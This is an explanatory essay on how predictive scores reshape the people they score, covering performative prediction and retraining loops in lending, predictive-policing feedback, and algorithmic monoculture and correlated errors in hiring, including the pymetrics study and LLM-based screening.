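That is a disappointing result after ten years of accurate predictions, and the most likely explanation is that the scores changed few decisions. The state's education department said the predictions could lead to critical interventions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no guidance on how to act on them, and that nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. A teacher who learns that a student is at high risk, but has no money for a tutor, can do little about it.

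A red label could also do harm. Psychologists have long reported that pupils do better when teachers expect more of them (the Pygmalion effect), so a warning might lower expectations for the children it was supposed to help. Some schools may have given these children more support while others gave up on them, and the effects could cancel out to an average close to zero. There is no way to tell whether this happened without records of what the schools did.

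Perdomo and his co-authors also question whether schools needed a score for each child. Wisconsin's schools are highly segregated, and Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that data on whole schools or districts identify likely dropouts just as reliably. The state could then send money or staff to the schools where many children drop out, which Perdomo called "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". He and his co-authors argue that this holds even if the individual predictions are very accurate and schools have effective help to offer. Such a plan would miss a struggling child in a school where nearly everyone graduates, but it would not put a red mark beside anyone's name. The state would also start by making a decision about help, which the Wisconsin system left to whoever opened the list.

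## What happens when a model is retrained on people it has changed

Lenders and employers usually retrain a model when its predictions start to go wrong, which is sensible when the cause is a recession or an ageing population. But if the model's scores have changed the people it scores, retraining fits the new version to outcomes that the old version helped produce, and the new version will change outcomes in turn. Over many rounds, the predictions may stabilize, swing back and forth, or keep moving in one direction.

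### A score that settles too high

Suppose a group of similar borrowers would default 10% of the time if their lender treated them as riskless. The lender charges more when it predicts more risk, and every percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate. If *p* is the predicted risk and *q* the actual one,

*q* = 0.1 + 0.5*p*.

The lender's first model predicts a 40% default rate, which leads to an actual rate of 30%. The lender retrains the model on that result, and the new version predicts 30%. Interest rates fall, and 25% of borrowers default. The next version predicts 25%, and 22.5% default. The predictions approach 20%, where retraining no longer changes them, because a prediction of 20% leads to a default rate of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2.

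The lender's model now predicts a 20% default rate and 20% default, so the score is perfectly calibrated and nothing in the lender's records looks wrong. Yet that rate is twice the 10% that a prediction of zero would produce. Retraining helped at first because the original model was too pessimistic. But a lender that started with a prediction of zero would have seen 10% default, decided that its model was too optimistic, and retrained it to predict 10%, then 15%, then 17.5%, moving towards the same 20%.

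The slope of one half keeps the arithmetic simple but is probably too steep. Duarte and Fonseca estimate that, for people with black marks on their reports, at least 13% of the link between scores and default is self-fulfilling, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.13. With that slope, the borrowers in the example would settle at 11.5%.

Economists worried about this kind of loop long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast must come true even after publication, provided that the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of the modern field, illustrates the argument with a square that has the forecast on the horizontal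 axis and the outcome on the vertical. The line showing the outcome of each forecast runs unbroken from the left edge to the right, so it must cross the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. In the lending example they are equal at 20%. The argument proves that such a forecast exists, but doesn't show that it is desirable.

### Stable and optimal models

In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt extended this idea from a single forecast to a whole model in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that gave the field its name. They write *θ* for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(*θ*) for the distribution of data that the scorer would see after deploying that model. D(*θ*) covers people's features as well as their outcomes, so it reflects both the applicant who games a score and the borrower who defaults because of one.

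Let ℓ(*z*; *θ*) be the loss, or penalty for error, when the model predicts for a person with record *z*. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(*θ*) = average of ℓ(*z*; *θ*) over people drawn from D(*θ*).

A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that the first model produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data it would itself produce.

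The stable model and the optimal model can differ. In the lending example, the expected squared error is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*q* − *p*)², where *q* is the actual default rate and *p* is the predicted rate. The first term is the uncertainty about which borrowers will default, and the second is the penalty for predicting the wrong rate. The error is 0.16 at the stable prediction of 20%, and 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 at a prediction of zero. Zero is the optimal prediction, even though it understates the risk, because it produces a group whose behaviour is easier to predict.

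The lender could easily miss this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scorer can check whether a model is stable using only data collected while that model is in use, but checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would perform in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data give no reason to change the model.

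One partial remedy, which Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest for bank loans, is to predict default separately for each interest rate. The lender would then see that the same borrowers default less at lower rates, but only if it has charged similar borrowers different rates.

### When retraining settles

The main theorem in *Performative Prediction* gives conditions under which repeated retraining reaches a single stable point from any start. It uses three numbers:

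- *ε*, the sensitivity, limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If two models are a distance *d* apart, the data they produce differ by at most *εd*. (The measure of difference is the "earth mover's distance", the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other.)
- *β*, the smoothness of the loss, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.
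- *γ*, the strong convexity of the loss, describes how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. A large *γ* means a steep bowl with a well-defined bottom, and a *γ* of zero allows a flat one.

Retraining converges if *ε* < *γ*/*β*, that is, if the population's response to the model is weak enough relative to how tightly the data determine the model.

The proof shows that retraining brings any two models closer together. Take two models a distance *d* apart and retrain each on the data it produces. Those data differ by at most *εd*, so the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most *βεd*. Training looks for the bottom of the bowl, where the slope is zero. Since the slope changes by at least *γ* for each unit of distance, a difference of *βεd* can move the bottom by at most *βεd*/*γ*. If G(*θ*) is the model that results from retraining *θ*, then

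distance between G(*θ*) and G(*φ*) ≤ (*εβ*/*γ*) × distance between *θ* and *φ*.

When *εβ*/*γ* is below 1, the map G brings any two models closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is then exactly one model that G leaves unchanged, and every other model moves towards it. In the lending example, *β* and *γ* are both 2 and *ε* is 0.5, so the factor is one half and the gap to 20% halved with each retraining.

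Convergence can still take too long to matter. With a factor of 0.5, seven rounds of retraining reduce the gap to less than a hundredth of its original size. With a factor of 0.95, that takes 90 rounds, or 90 years for a lender that retrains once a year.

A second theorem in the paper shows that stable and optimal models lie close together when the population responds weakly. The distance between them is at most 2*Lε*/*γ*, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes with the data. In the lending example this bound is 1, which is uninformative because all predictions lie between 0 and 1. If *ε* were 0.01, the bound would be 0.02 and a stable model would be nearly optimal.

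### Learning and steering

"Optimal" in this theory means most accurate, which may be good or bad for the people scored. A riskier group might have a default rate of *q* = 0.4 + 0.5*p*. Retraining settles at a prediction of 80%, where the expected squared error is 0.16. If the lender predicts certain default instead, the default rate rises to 90% and the error falls to 0.10.

| | Safer group | Riskier group |
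|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 0.1 + 0.5*p* | 0.4 + 0.5*p* |
| Stable prediction | 20% | 80% |
| Default and error at that prediction | 20%, 0.16 | 80%, 0.16 |
| Most accurate prediction | 0% | 100% |
| Default and error at that prediction | 10%, 0.10 | 90%, 0.10 |

A scorer rewarded for accuracy therefore gains by making the riskier group worse off and the safer group better off, even if it has no preference between near-certain default and near-certain repayment. With this slope, the threshold between the two groups is a default rate of 25% at a prediction of zero. Lower predictions reduce the error for groups below that threshold, and higher predictions reduce it for groups above.

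The coin-toss example in *Performative Prediction* has the same property in a milder form. Suppose that if predictions had no effect, one group would have a 70% chance of some outcome and another a 30% chance. With modest feedback, the stable model predicts 75% and 25%, which match the actual rates. The most accurate model exaggerates the difference and predicts 83% and 17%, which moves the actual rates to about 77% and 23%.

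Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways of being accurate by splitting the performative risk of a new model. Write Risk(*θ*, D) for the average loss of model *θ* on data D, and let *φ* be the model now in use. Then

PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, D(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, D(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, D(*φ*))].

The first term is the new model's error on people as they are now, and reducing it is called learning. The term in brackets is how much that error changes because people change, and reducing it is called steering. For the riskier group, a move from 80% to 100% gives 0.20 + (0.10 − 0.20) = 0.10.

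The split also shows how a company could steer its customers without intending to. An analyst who tests the 100% prediction on last year's borrowers will see the error rise from 0.16 to 0.20 and reject the model, so ordinary retraining never selects it. But if the company tries several models on live customers and keeps the one that is most accurate on the customers it scored, it will choose the harsh model and report it as an improvement.

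The lender would normally notice the lost money, but a vendor paid for accuracy might not. Any scorer's ability to steer the population also depends on its performative power, which is how much its choices can change that population.

### What old versions of a model reveal

One model's records cannot show how far its predictions cause the outcomes, but a series of versions sometimes can. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies the rule behind both lending examples:

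next prediction = *s* + *b* × current prediction.

Here *s* is the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model (the "stable signal"), and *b* is the strength of the feedback. The stable point is *s*/(1 − *b*), which gives 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the safer group and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the riskier one.

Three successive versions are enough to find *b*. The lender's first predictions were 40%, 30% and 25%. They fell by 10 points and then by 5, so *b* is 5/10, or 0.5. Then *s* is 30% − 0.5 × 40%, or 10%, which is what would happen at a prediction of zero, though the lender has never tried one.

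This calculation needs large samples and stable conditions. If a recession begins between the second and third versions, the lender will mistake its effect for feedback. Hardt shows that the method fails when the response changes over time, unless one knows something about how it changes. The method also works only while the predictions are still changing. Once they have settled at 20%, every version is the same and new records add no information about *b*. A lender that wants to know how much default its score causes should therefore keep its early models and their results.

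Hardt also shows that when feedback is strong (*b* is 1 or more) and plain retraining never settles, adding a penalty on large predictions can make it settle. With a penalty of size *δ*, the stable point becomes *s*/(1 + *δ* − *b*), and retraining reaches it whenever 1 + *δ* exceeds *b*. The sizes of the predictions are then wrong, but their order still follows the stable signal, as long as *b* is the same for everyone. This holds even if a video's place on the page accounts for 90% of its clicks and its quality for only 10%.

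In the lending example, a penalty of 0.5 would lower the predicted default rate to 10% for the safer group and 40% for the riskier one. Actual default rates would fall from 20% to 15% in the safer group and from 80% to 60% in the riskier one. Both groups would be better off, but because the model would underestimate their risk, an auditor who looked only at calibration would prefer the model without the penalty, which causes more defaults.

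The ranking can reverse when people differ in how strongly they respond. Suppose one group has a stable signal of 15% and a feedback strength of 0.2, perhaps because its members have savings. Another has a signal of 10% but a feedback strength of 0.6, because a slightly higher payment can push its members into default. Retraining settles at about 19% for the first group and 25% for the second. The lender now ranks the second group as riskier, although it would default less often than the first if the lender treated both as riskless. Hardt's mathematics allows for such differences, and they are plausible, since Duarte and Fonseca found self-fulfilling default only among people who already had black marks.

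### Applicants the lender never sees

So far every borrower has received a loan at some price. But lenders have no repayment records for the people they refuse, so retraining on the records they do have cannot correct some errors.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%. If its model predicts a 10% risk for taxi drivers when their true risk is 30%, the lender makes the loans, sees the defaults and corrects the model at the next retraining. If the model predicts 30% when their true risk is 10%, the lender refuses them all and gets no repayment data to correct the mistake.

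The second error can come from bad luck alone. Suppose the lender tries out many small groups, with 20 borrowers from each, and the true risk in every group is 10%. In about 4% of the groups, five or more borrowers will default, and a model fitted to those results will shut these groups out. Groups that start with unusually few defaults stay in the data, and their estimated risk later rises to the true level. The lasting errors are therefore mostly against applicants, and small or unfamiliar groups are the most exposed to them. Fybish and Susnjak describe an extreme form in which each round of decisions leaves less data on a group until it disappears from the training set.

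Convergence theorems do not rule out this problem. Hardt's results allow a model to change the mix of people in the data in any way, as long as no kind of person disappears from it, but refusing applicants can remove a kind of person entirely. The model that refuses every taxi driver may also be a stable point, because it looks optimal on the data its own use produces. Lending to a few refused applicants at random would supply the missing records, though some of those loans would not be repaid.

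### Predictive policing

Police data are selective in a similar way, because officers discover crime where they patrol. Hardt mentions predictive policing among the feedback loops that worry people. The software sends officers where it predicts crime, and the crimes they find become its new data. Ensign and colleagues modelled this loop in 2018 and proved that it can send police back to the same neighbourhoods again and again, regardless of the true crime rate.

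Suppose two neighbourhoods start with 100 recorded crimes each, and software divides patrols in proportion to recorded crime. A patrol finds a crime 20% of the time in the first neighbourhood and 10% of the time in the second, so equal patrols would record about twice as many crimes in the first. But because the first neighbourhood has more crime, its records grow faster, and the software sends it more patrols, which record still more crime. By the time police have recorded 10,000 crimes there, they will have recorded only about 1,000 in the second, and the software will send ten patrols to the first for each one it sends to the second. When the first reaches a million recorded crimes, the ratio will be about a hundred to one.

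If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime, an initial imbalance in the records neither grows nor shrinks. A neighbourhood that starts with 60% of the recorded crime gets 60% of the patrols, and those patrols find about 60% of the newly recorded crime.

Ensign and colleagues also showed that police could prevent the runaway loop by changing the software's inputs, without access to its inner workings. The change gives less weight to crimes discovered in places that officers visit often. In the example, dividing discovered crimes by patrols gives the true rates of 20% and 10%. Crimes that residents report depend less on where officers go, so including them weakens the loop but does not remove it.

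This model covers only the records and leaves out any effect that patrols have on crime. If patrols deter crime, heavy policing lowers the number of crimes each patrol finds, which counteracts the effect modeled here. The correction would still be worth making, because without it nobody could tell from the records whether crime had fallen or patrols had moved.

### Cut-offs and other limits

The convergence theorem requires small changes in a model to have small effects. Decisions based on a cut-off break this condition. Imagine a school that helps every pupil whose predicted risk of dropping out is at least one half, and suppose that all the pupils graduate with help and all drop out without it. If the model predicts certain dropout, everyone gets help and graduates. Retrained on that year, it predicts no risk, so nobody gets help and everyone drops out. The predictions alternate between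 1 and 0 for ever, and no stable model exists. (The example comes from *Performative Prediction*, though the school is added here.)

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the theory's usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice" because cut-offs are so common. Their earlier paper, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), gives the example of Wisconsin's dropout system, reporting a jump in graduation rates at its cut-off. The Wisconsin evaluation could not rule out that the labels had no effect, so it is weak evidence for a large jump. The objection to the restrictions doesn't depend on the Wisconsin example, since a lender that refuses everyone above a certain risk also treats two nearly identical people very differently if they fall on either side of its cut-off.

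Strong feedback is a problem even without cut-offs. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that once *εβ*/*γ* is slightly above 1, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. This holds even with squared error and a population that responds linearly. The result describes the worst case for models with many parameters, so simple problems may still be easy. They also warn that a heavier penalty, which can force retraining to settle, may remove the stable points that were worth finding.

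Farina and Perdomo avoid these obstacles by letting the scorer choose at random among several versions of the model. The versions come from a training method that, over time, does about as well as the best single model would have done in hindsight. A random mixture of them is stable on average, however the population responds. The method can be as simple as retraining on all past data instead of only the latest. In the school example, the predictions then settle close to one half.

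The drawback is that outcomes keep changing after the model settles. Predictions hover around the cut-off, so the school still helps about half of its year groups and leaves the other half to drop out. With a random mixture, two identical applicants can also get different scores because the lender drew different models for them. The method may still be practical, because Farina and Perdomo later reduced the number of models a scorer must try out, which matters to a company that can change its model only a few dozen times a year.

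The basic theory also assumes that a population responds to each model as if it were the first. But borrowers carry debts and missed payments from earlier years, so if the lender in the first example switched to a prediction of zero, default would probably not fall to 10% at once. A lender that retrained after one year might abandon that prediction too early. Farina and Perdomo's result extends to populations that respond to the whole history of models. It also does not require strong convexity, which the original theorem needs and which neural networks generally lack.

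Real scorers see only a sample of the population, and their sampling errors feed back too. If chance makes this year's estimate too high, the lender charges too much, more people default, and next year's estimate starts out too high as well. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, work out how such errors build up and how to allow for them. In the linear example with a feedback strength of 0.9, the accumulated error grows to about 2.3 times the error from one year's sample. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, which counts only the latest sample, would contain the right value about 61% of the time. The same problem affects other measures of uncertainty. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the same number determines whether retraining converges and whether valid prediction intervals are possible.

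Gao and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall in simulations, including one based on a real study of school pupils. But they had to simulate the pupils' responses to the predictions, just as *Performative Prediction* used real credit data but simulated the borrowers' reactions. A lender that wanted to apply the theorem would first have to measure *ε* for its own customers by changing its model and observing how they respond.

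## How shared scores make institutions, applicants and rejections alike

Many employers buy their hiring scores from the same few vendors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 (the largest American companies) and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used algorithms from the vendor HireVue.

Critics fear that shared scores will make everything more alike, which can mean three things. Organisations may adopt the same practices, which sociologists call institutional isomorphism. Applicants may present themselves in similar ways, as people do when they emphasise their analytical traits when an AI assesses them. Or every employer may reject the same person, which is called systemic rejection.

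Institutions, applicants and rejections can each become more alike without the others doing so. Banks that buy from the same vendor may accept quite different people, because the vendor fits a separate model for each bank. An applicant may be rejected by two employers with different vendors, either because the vendors' models make similar mistakes or because the applicant is wrong for both jobs. HireVue's market share is evidence that its customers share a practice, but we can't tell from it whether they reject the same people.

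### Why organisations might choose the same vendor

The best-known theory of why organisations grow alike comes from *The iron cage revisited* by the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000), first published in 1983. They argue that once organisations form a recognisable field, such as banking, people who try to change their organisation for good reasons end up making it more like the others. They attribute this to coercive, mimetic and normative processes.

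Coercive pressure comes from the law and from organisations that others depend on. For many years Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages, required FICO scores from lenders that wanted to sell them loans. Hiring has no equally clear case, though a law that requires audits of hiring software could push small employers towards vendors whose software has already been audited.

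Mimetic pressure is the temptation to copy others when nobody knows what works. An employer that can't tell which software finds good workers may buy whatever a successful rival uses. Normative pressure comes from the professions. Human-resources managers take similar courses, attend the same conferences and move between companies, and they may choose a vendor they already know when they change jobs.

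The mortgage rule is a documented requirement, but the hiring examples are inferences from the theory. HireVue's share would look the same whether employers had copied one another or had each compared the products and picked the cheapest. Telling these explanations apart would take evidence of how employers chose.

The theory is also easy to misuse. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* notes that many researchers came to treat isomorphism as the cause of a practice's spread, when it was meant to be a possible result. Beckert's *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (2010) adds that DiMaggio and Powell never claimed that convergence was more important than divergence. Some convergence may also be only formal. Recruiters may be able to ignore software that their employer has bought, whereas law schools could not ignore their rankings.

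### When a better model makes hiring worse

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, so that one fault can affect them all. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that employers who share a model can hire weaker candidates on average than if they had relied on their own recruiters, even if the model is more accurate than those recruiters and never breaks down.

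A small example with invented numbers shows how. Two employers have one job each, and the pool contains one outstanding applicant among many ordinary ones. Each employer's recruiters spot the outstanding applicant 50% of the time, and a vendor's model does so 70% of the time. An assessment that misses this applicant ranks them too low for either employer to reach, and different assessors make their mistakes independently. The employers hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. One employer's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant is then:

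| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses its own recruiters | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Employer uses the model | 52.5% | 35% |

The model improves an employer's chances whatever the rival does, so both employers buy it. Each then has a 35% chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, down from 37.5% when neither used it. The chances fall because a single miss by the shared model hides the applicant from both employers, which happens 30% of the time, while separate recruiters both miss the applicant only 25% of the time.

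Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate model that has this effect if two conditions hold. First, a separate opinion must be useful, meaning that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, each list's top choice is better, on average, than its second choice. Second, an employer who hires second must do better when the employer before it used a less accurate method. Some standard models of ranking errors meet both conditions, but others do not. In one common model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in one simulation with 15 candidates, the second employer did better by using the same ranking as the first.

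The loss from sharing a model is often small. In one of their examples with three employers, the average hire is worth 0.551 with the shared model and 0.552 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, with two employers, the loss is about 4%. They also construct much worse cases, in which hiring goes from a gain to a loss. In the example above, the problem disappears once the model identifies the outstanding applicant more than 75% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the largest possible loss in a related model of hiring, concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare".

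### One vendor and 156 employers

An employer may barely notice these losses, but an applicant whom every employer overlooks will. Bommasani and colleagues studied how often this happens using records from the hiring vendor pymetrics, which cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics had no power to veto the findings.

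Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games that are supposed to measure traits such as altruism, risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The software recommends applicants who score above 0.5. Employers probably reject most of the others, about 42% of applications, without considering them further. Pymetrics stores the game results for 330 days, so an applicant who applies to another client in that time is scored on the same results.

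People who apply to two of these companies get the same score only if the companies share a model, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, describes them as "getting the same score, twice". The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company, but very few people applied to two employers with the same one. More often, the old game results go into a different model, which may weigh them differently.

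Rejections still clustered. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. The 4% figure appears in the paper's abstract, but it represents only about 20 people, because just 522 applied to exactly ten positions. The 10% figure is more reliable because it represents roughly 3,600 of 35,712 people.

### What chance would produce

Some people will fail everywhere through bad luck, so the 4% should be compared with the rate expected by chance. Raising the average rejection rate to the tenth power gives a misleading estimate of that rate. The result, 0.418¹⁰, is about 0.016%, which makes the 4% look about 250 times the chance rate.

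This calculation is wrong because positions reject different shares of their applicants and people apply to different positions. If half of all applicants choose ten positions that each reject 70%, and the other half choose ten that each reject 14%, the average rejection rate is 42%, and its tenth power is 0.017%. But even if every decision is independent, 2.8% of the first half and almost nobody in the second half will be rejected by all ten positions. That is 1.4% of all applicants, about 80 times the calculated share.

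Bommasani and colleagues therefore calculated the baseline separately for each person. If someone applies to *k* positions with rejection rates *r*₁ to *r*ₖ, independent decisions would reject that person everywhere with probability

*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ.

The baseline is the average of this product over everyone who made *k* applications. The observed rate was higher than the baseline for every number of applications examined, and the overall difference was far too large to be due to chance.

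Shared software is one possible reason, and differences between applicants are another. The baseline treats everyone who applies for a position as interchangeable, but someone badly suited to office work may fail ten screenings for office jobs even if ten people conduct them independently. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside measure of applicants' quality, so they could not separate these explanations.

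To show that the pattern is unusual, they compared it with an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every company rejected was close to the baseline. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters designed the applications to be equally appealing. Without differences in quality, rejections will look nearly independent even if the same companies would have agreed about real applicants.

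A rate above the baseline also doesn't mean that more people fail everywhere. In the experiment, 28.9% of the fictitious applicants with four applications got no callback, almost three times the share of pymetrics applicants who got no recommendation, because callbacks are much rarer than recommendations.

### Whether the rejected chose the wrong jobs

People who failed everywhere might just have applied for unsuitable jobs. Bommasani and colleagues could test this because the software always gives the same result for the same game data. At their request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 models, with usable results for 939 people. Even the least successful got 52 recommendations, so the software had not shut any of them out completely.

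But nobody applies for 495 jobs, and a software developer gains little from a recommendation for warehouse work. The researchers therefore limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the models the person had actually faced, an average of 145 per person. They then drew different numbers of applications at random from each person's set. It took 25 applications to bring the share of people who failed everywhere below one in 1,000, whereas 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

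Applying more widely would therefore have helped, but less than if the decisions had been independent. The simulation can't show whether people would have been good at the jobs, because suitability was judged only by the vendor's own models. The records also leave out applications to other companies. Someone whom pymetrics' software rejected three times may have found work with an employer that used a different vendor or none.

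### Racial disparities that averages hide

American regulators compare how often employers select people from different groups. Under the four-fifths rule, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most-selected group's. Across all positions, pymetrics' software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The vendor's researchers had also pooled the data and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny.

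But pooling can hide large differences. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a warehouse job, and another 100 of each apply for a finance job. The software recommends 70 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse job, and 30 Black and 50 white applicants for the finance job. Overall it recommends half of each group, even though it recommends Black applicants for the finance job at 0.6 times the rate of white applicants.

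When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. Adverse impact here means that the software recommended a group at less than four-fifths the rate of the most-recommended group, and that the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. Of all applications from Black applicants, 25.9% went to positions with adverse impact against them, as did 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If the software had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-recommended group, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

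Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but that figure is a share of applications. Among Black applicants, 30.7% applied to at least one such position. All these results exclude the roughly 60% of applicants who did not state their race. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

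An employer with its own software could produce these disparities too, so they don't show that sharing a vendor causes bias. Kline and colleagues found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, at companies that did not all use the same vendor. Sharing a vendor mainly affects how far a fault can spread. Lichtenberg quotes Kathleen Creel, one of the pymetrics researchers, as saying that a dominant vendor's "quirks or shortfalls can be present across that entire sector".

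### Different models with similar mistakes

Employers could try to avoid monoculture by using different vendors, but this won't help much if the vendors' models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Some of the agreement may come from wrong answers that are especially tempting. Models from the same company tended to agree more, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

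The researchers also simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When the employers used different language models, about 20% got none. If they all used one model, 75% would get none, because every employer would interview the same quarter. Some of those excluded were presumably poor matches for the job, so not every exclusion was a failure.

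The models in the résumé test are about two years old. Newer models are more accurate, so their mistakes may be even more alike, but someone would have to repeat the test to find out.

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) examined whom this agreement harms. They tested ten open models from different developers before and after post-training, which turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. Each model repeatedly chose between two made-up applicants for a vacancy. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age, and counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

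The models excluded 5.6% of these applicants before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. Most of the increase came from greater agreement about things other than race, gender and age, probably the applicants' qualifications. Employers would generally want that agreement. But the exclusion rate after post-training ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age. It averaged 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones. Each older applicant had a younger counterpart with the same skills and work history, so agreement about qualifications can't explain the gap.

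The overall exclusion rates are harder to interpret. An excluded applicant in this experiment lost to the same rival under nearly every model, which is different from applying for ten jobs against different people. The models were also fairly small and judged short profiles instead of full résumés. The 17.3% is therefore not an estimate of how many real applicants would be rejected everywhere.

### The case for sharing a score

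Low exclusion isn't always a good sign, because employers that picked people by lottery would exclude almost nobody who applied often enough, but they would hire badly. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics have exaggerated the harm of shared scores. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without a job whether or not the employers use the same ranking. Even when they do, an applicant rejected by one employer may still be hired by the next, because the first has already hired its favourite.

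This argument works for a ranking, but pymetrics' software uses a pass mark. An applicant who scores 0.45 fails even if all the stronger applicants have found work elsewhere. The total number of jobs may stay the same, but this applicant gets another chance only if an employer with vacancies lowers the mark or considers people the software didn't recommend.

Kim and colleagues' simulations support part of the case for sharing. When each employer had only one job to fill, applicants who found work got employers they liked better if all employers used the same model. Strong applicants received several offers and could choose. Sharing also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who applied to 30 employers was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who applied to one when rankings were random, but only about twice as likely when employers shared a model. This helps people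 who lack the time or money to send out many applications.

Employers did best when they used the latest models from different companies. These models made more similar mistakes than a random mix of older and newer ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. Among employers that used language models, results were worst when they all relied on a single model picked at random. The results support using accurate models, but they don't show that every employer should use the same one.

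Shared scores are also more consistent and easier to audit. Two employers that use the same ranking won't judge the same qualifications differently, and an auditor who finds a bias in the ranking can correct it for both. Hedden and Raghavan point out that with many separate models, the outcome depends on how the rankings interact and on which employer hires first, so discrimination is harder to trace. In the pymetrics study, for example, the researchers could examine 156 employers because one company held all the records.

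Hedden and Raghavan concede that a single model can lose information that several models would provide. They answer that an ensemble, which combines many models into one score, can do as well as separate models or better, though they say it is unclear whether this is practical. An ensemble also improves less on a single model when its members make the same mistakes, as language models often do.

Critics also worry that a shared score could leave the same people out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent model will take account of new qualifications and recent job performance. But an applicant whom every employer rejects has no recent job performance to take into account.

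Shared models can prolong mistakes in lending too, because no rival with a different model will lend to a wrongly refused group and discover that its members repay. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a single model tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate over uncertain ones. They discuss Creel's proposal that individual employers randomise some of their screening decisions. That would give some rejected applicants another chance and show how they perform, but employers would have to pass over some people with higher scores.

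## How scoring drifts from its stated goal

A scorer can check whether a scoring system is drifting by tracking three figures over several years: the score, the proxy it predicts, and an independent measure of the stated goal. In an invented example, an employer wants people who will do a job well and buys a model that predicts how highly recruiters will rate each applicant. All three figures use the same 100-point scale.

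| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean applicant score | 60 | 72 |
| Recruiters' mean rating (the proxy) | 60 | 71 |
| Later job performance (the stated goal) | 60 | 61 |

The gap between score and performance has grown from nothing to 11 points. Applicants have changed in ways that recruiters like, but those changes have hardly affected their work. The middle row shows that the score still tracks recruiters' ratings, the model's proxy for performance. A vendor that checks its predictions against those ratings will therefore find nothing wrong, and retraining on them will preserve the gap. If the ratings had stayed at 60, the score would no longer match them, and retraining might well have fixed that.

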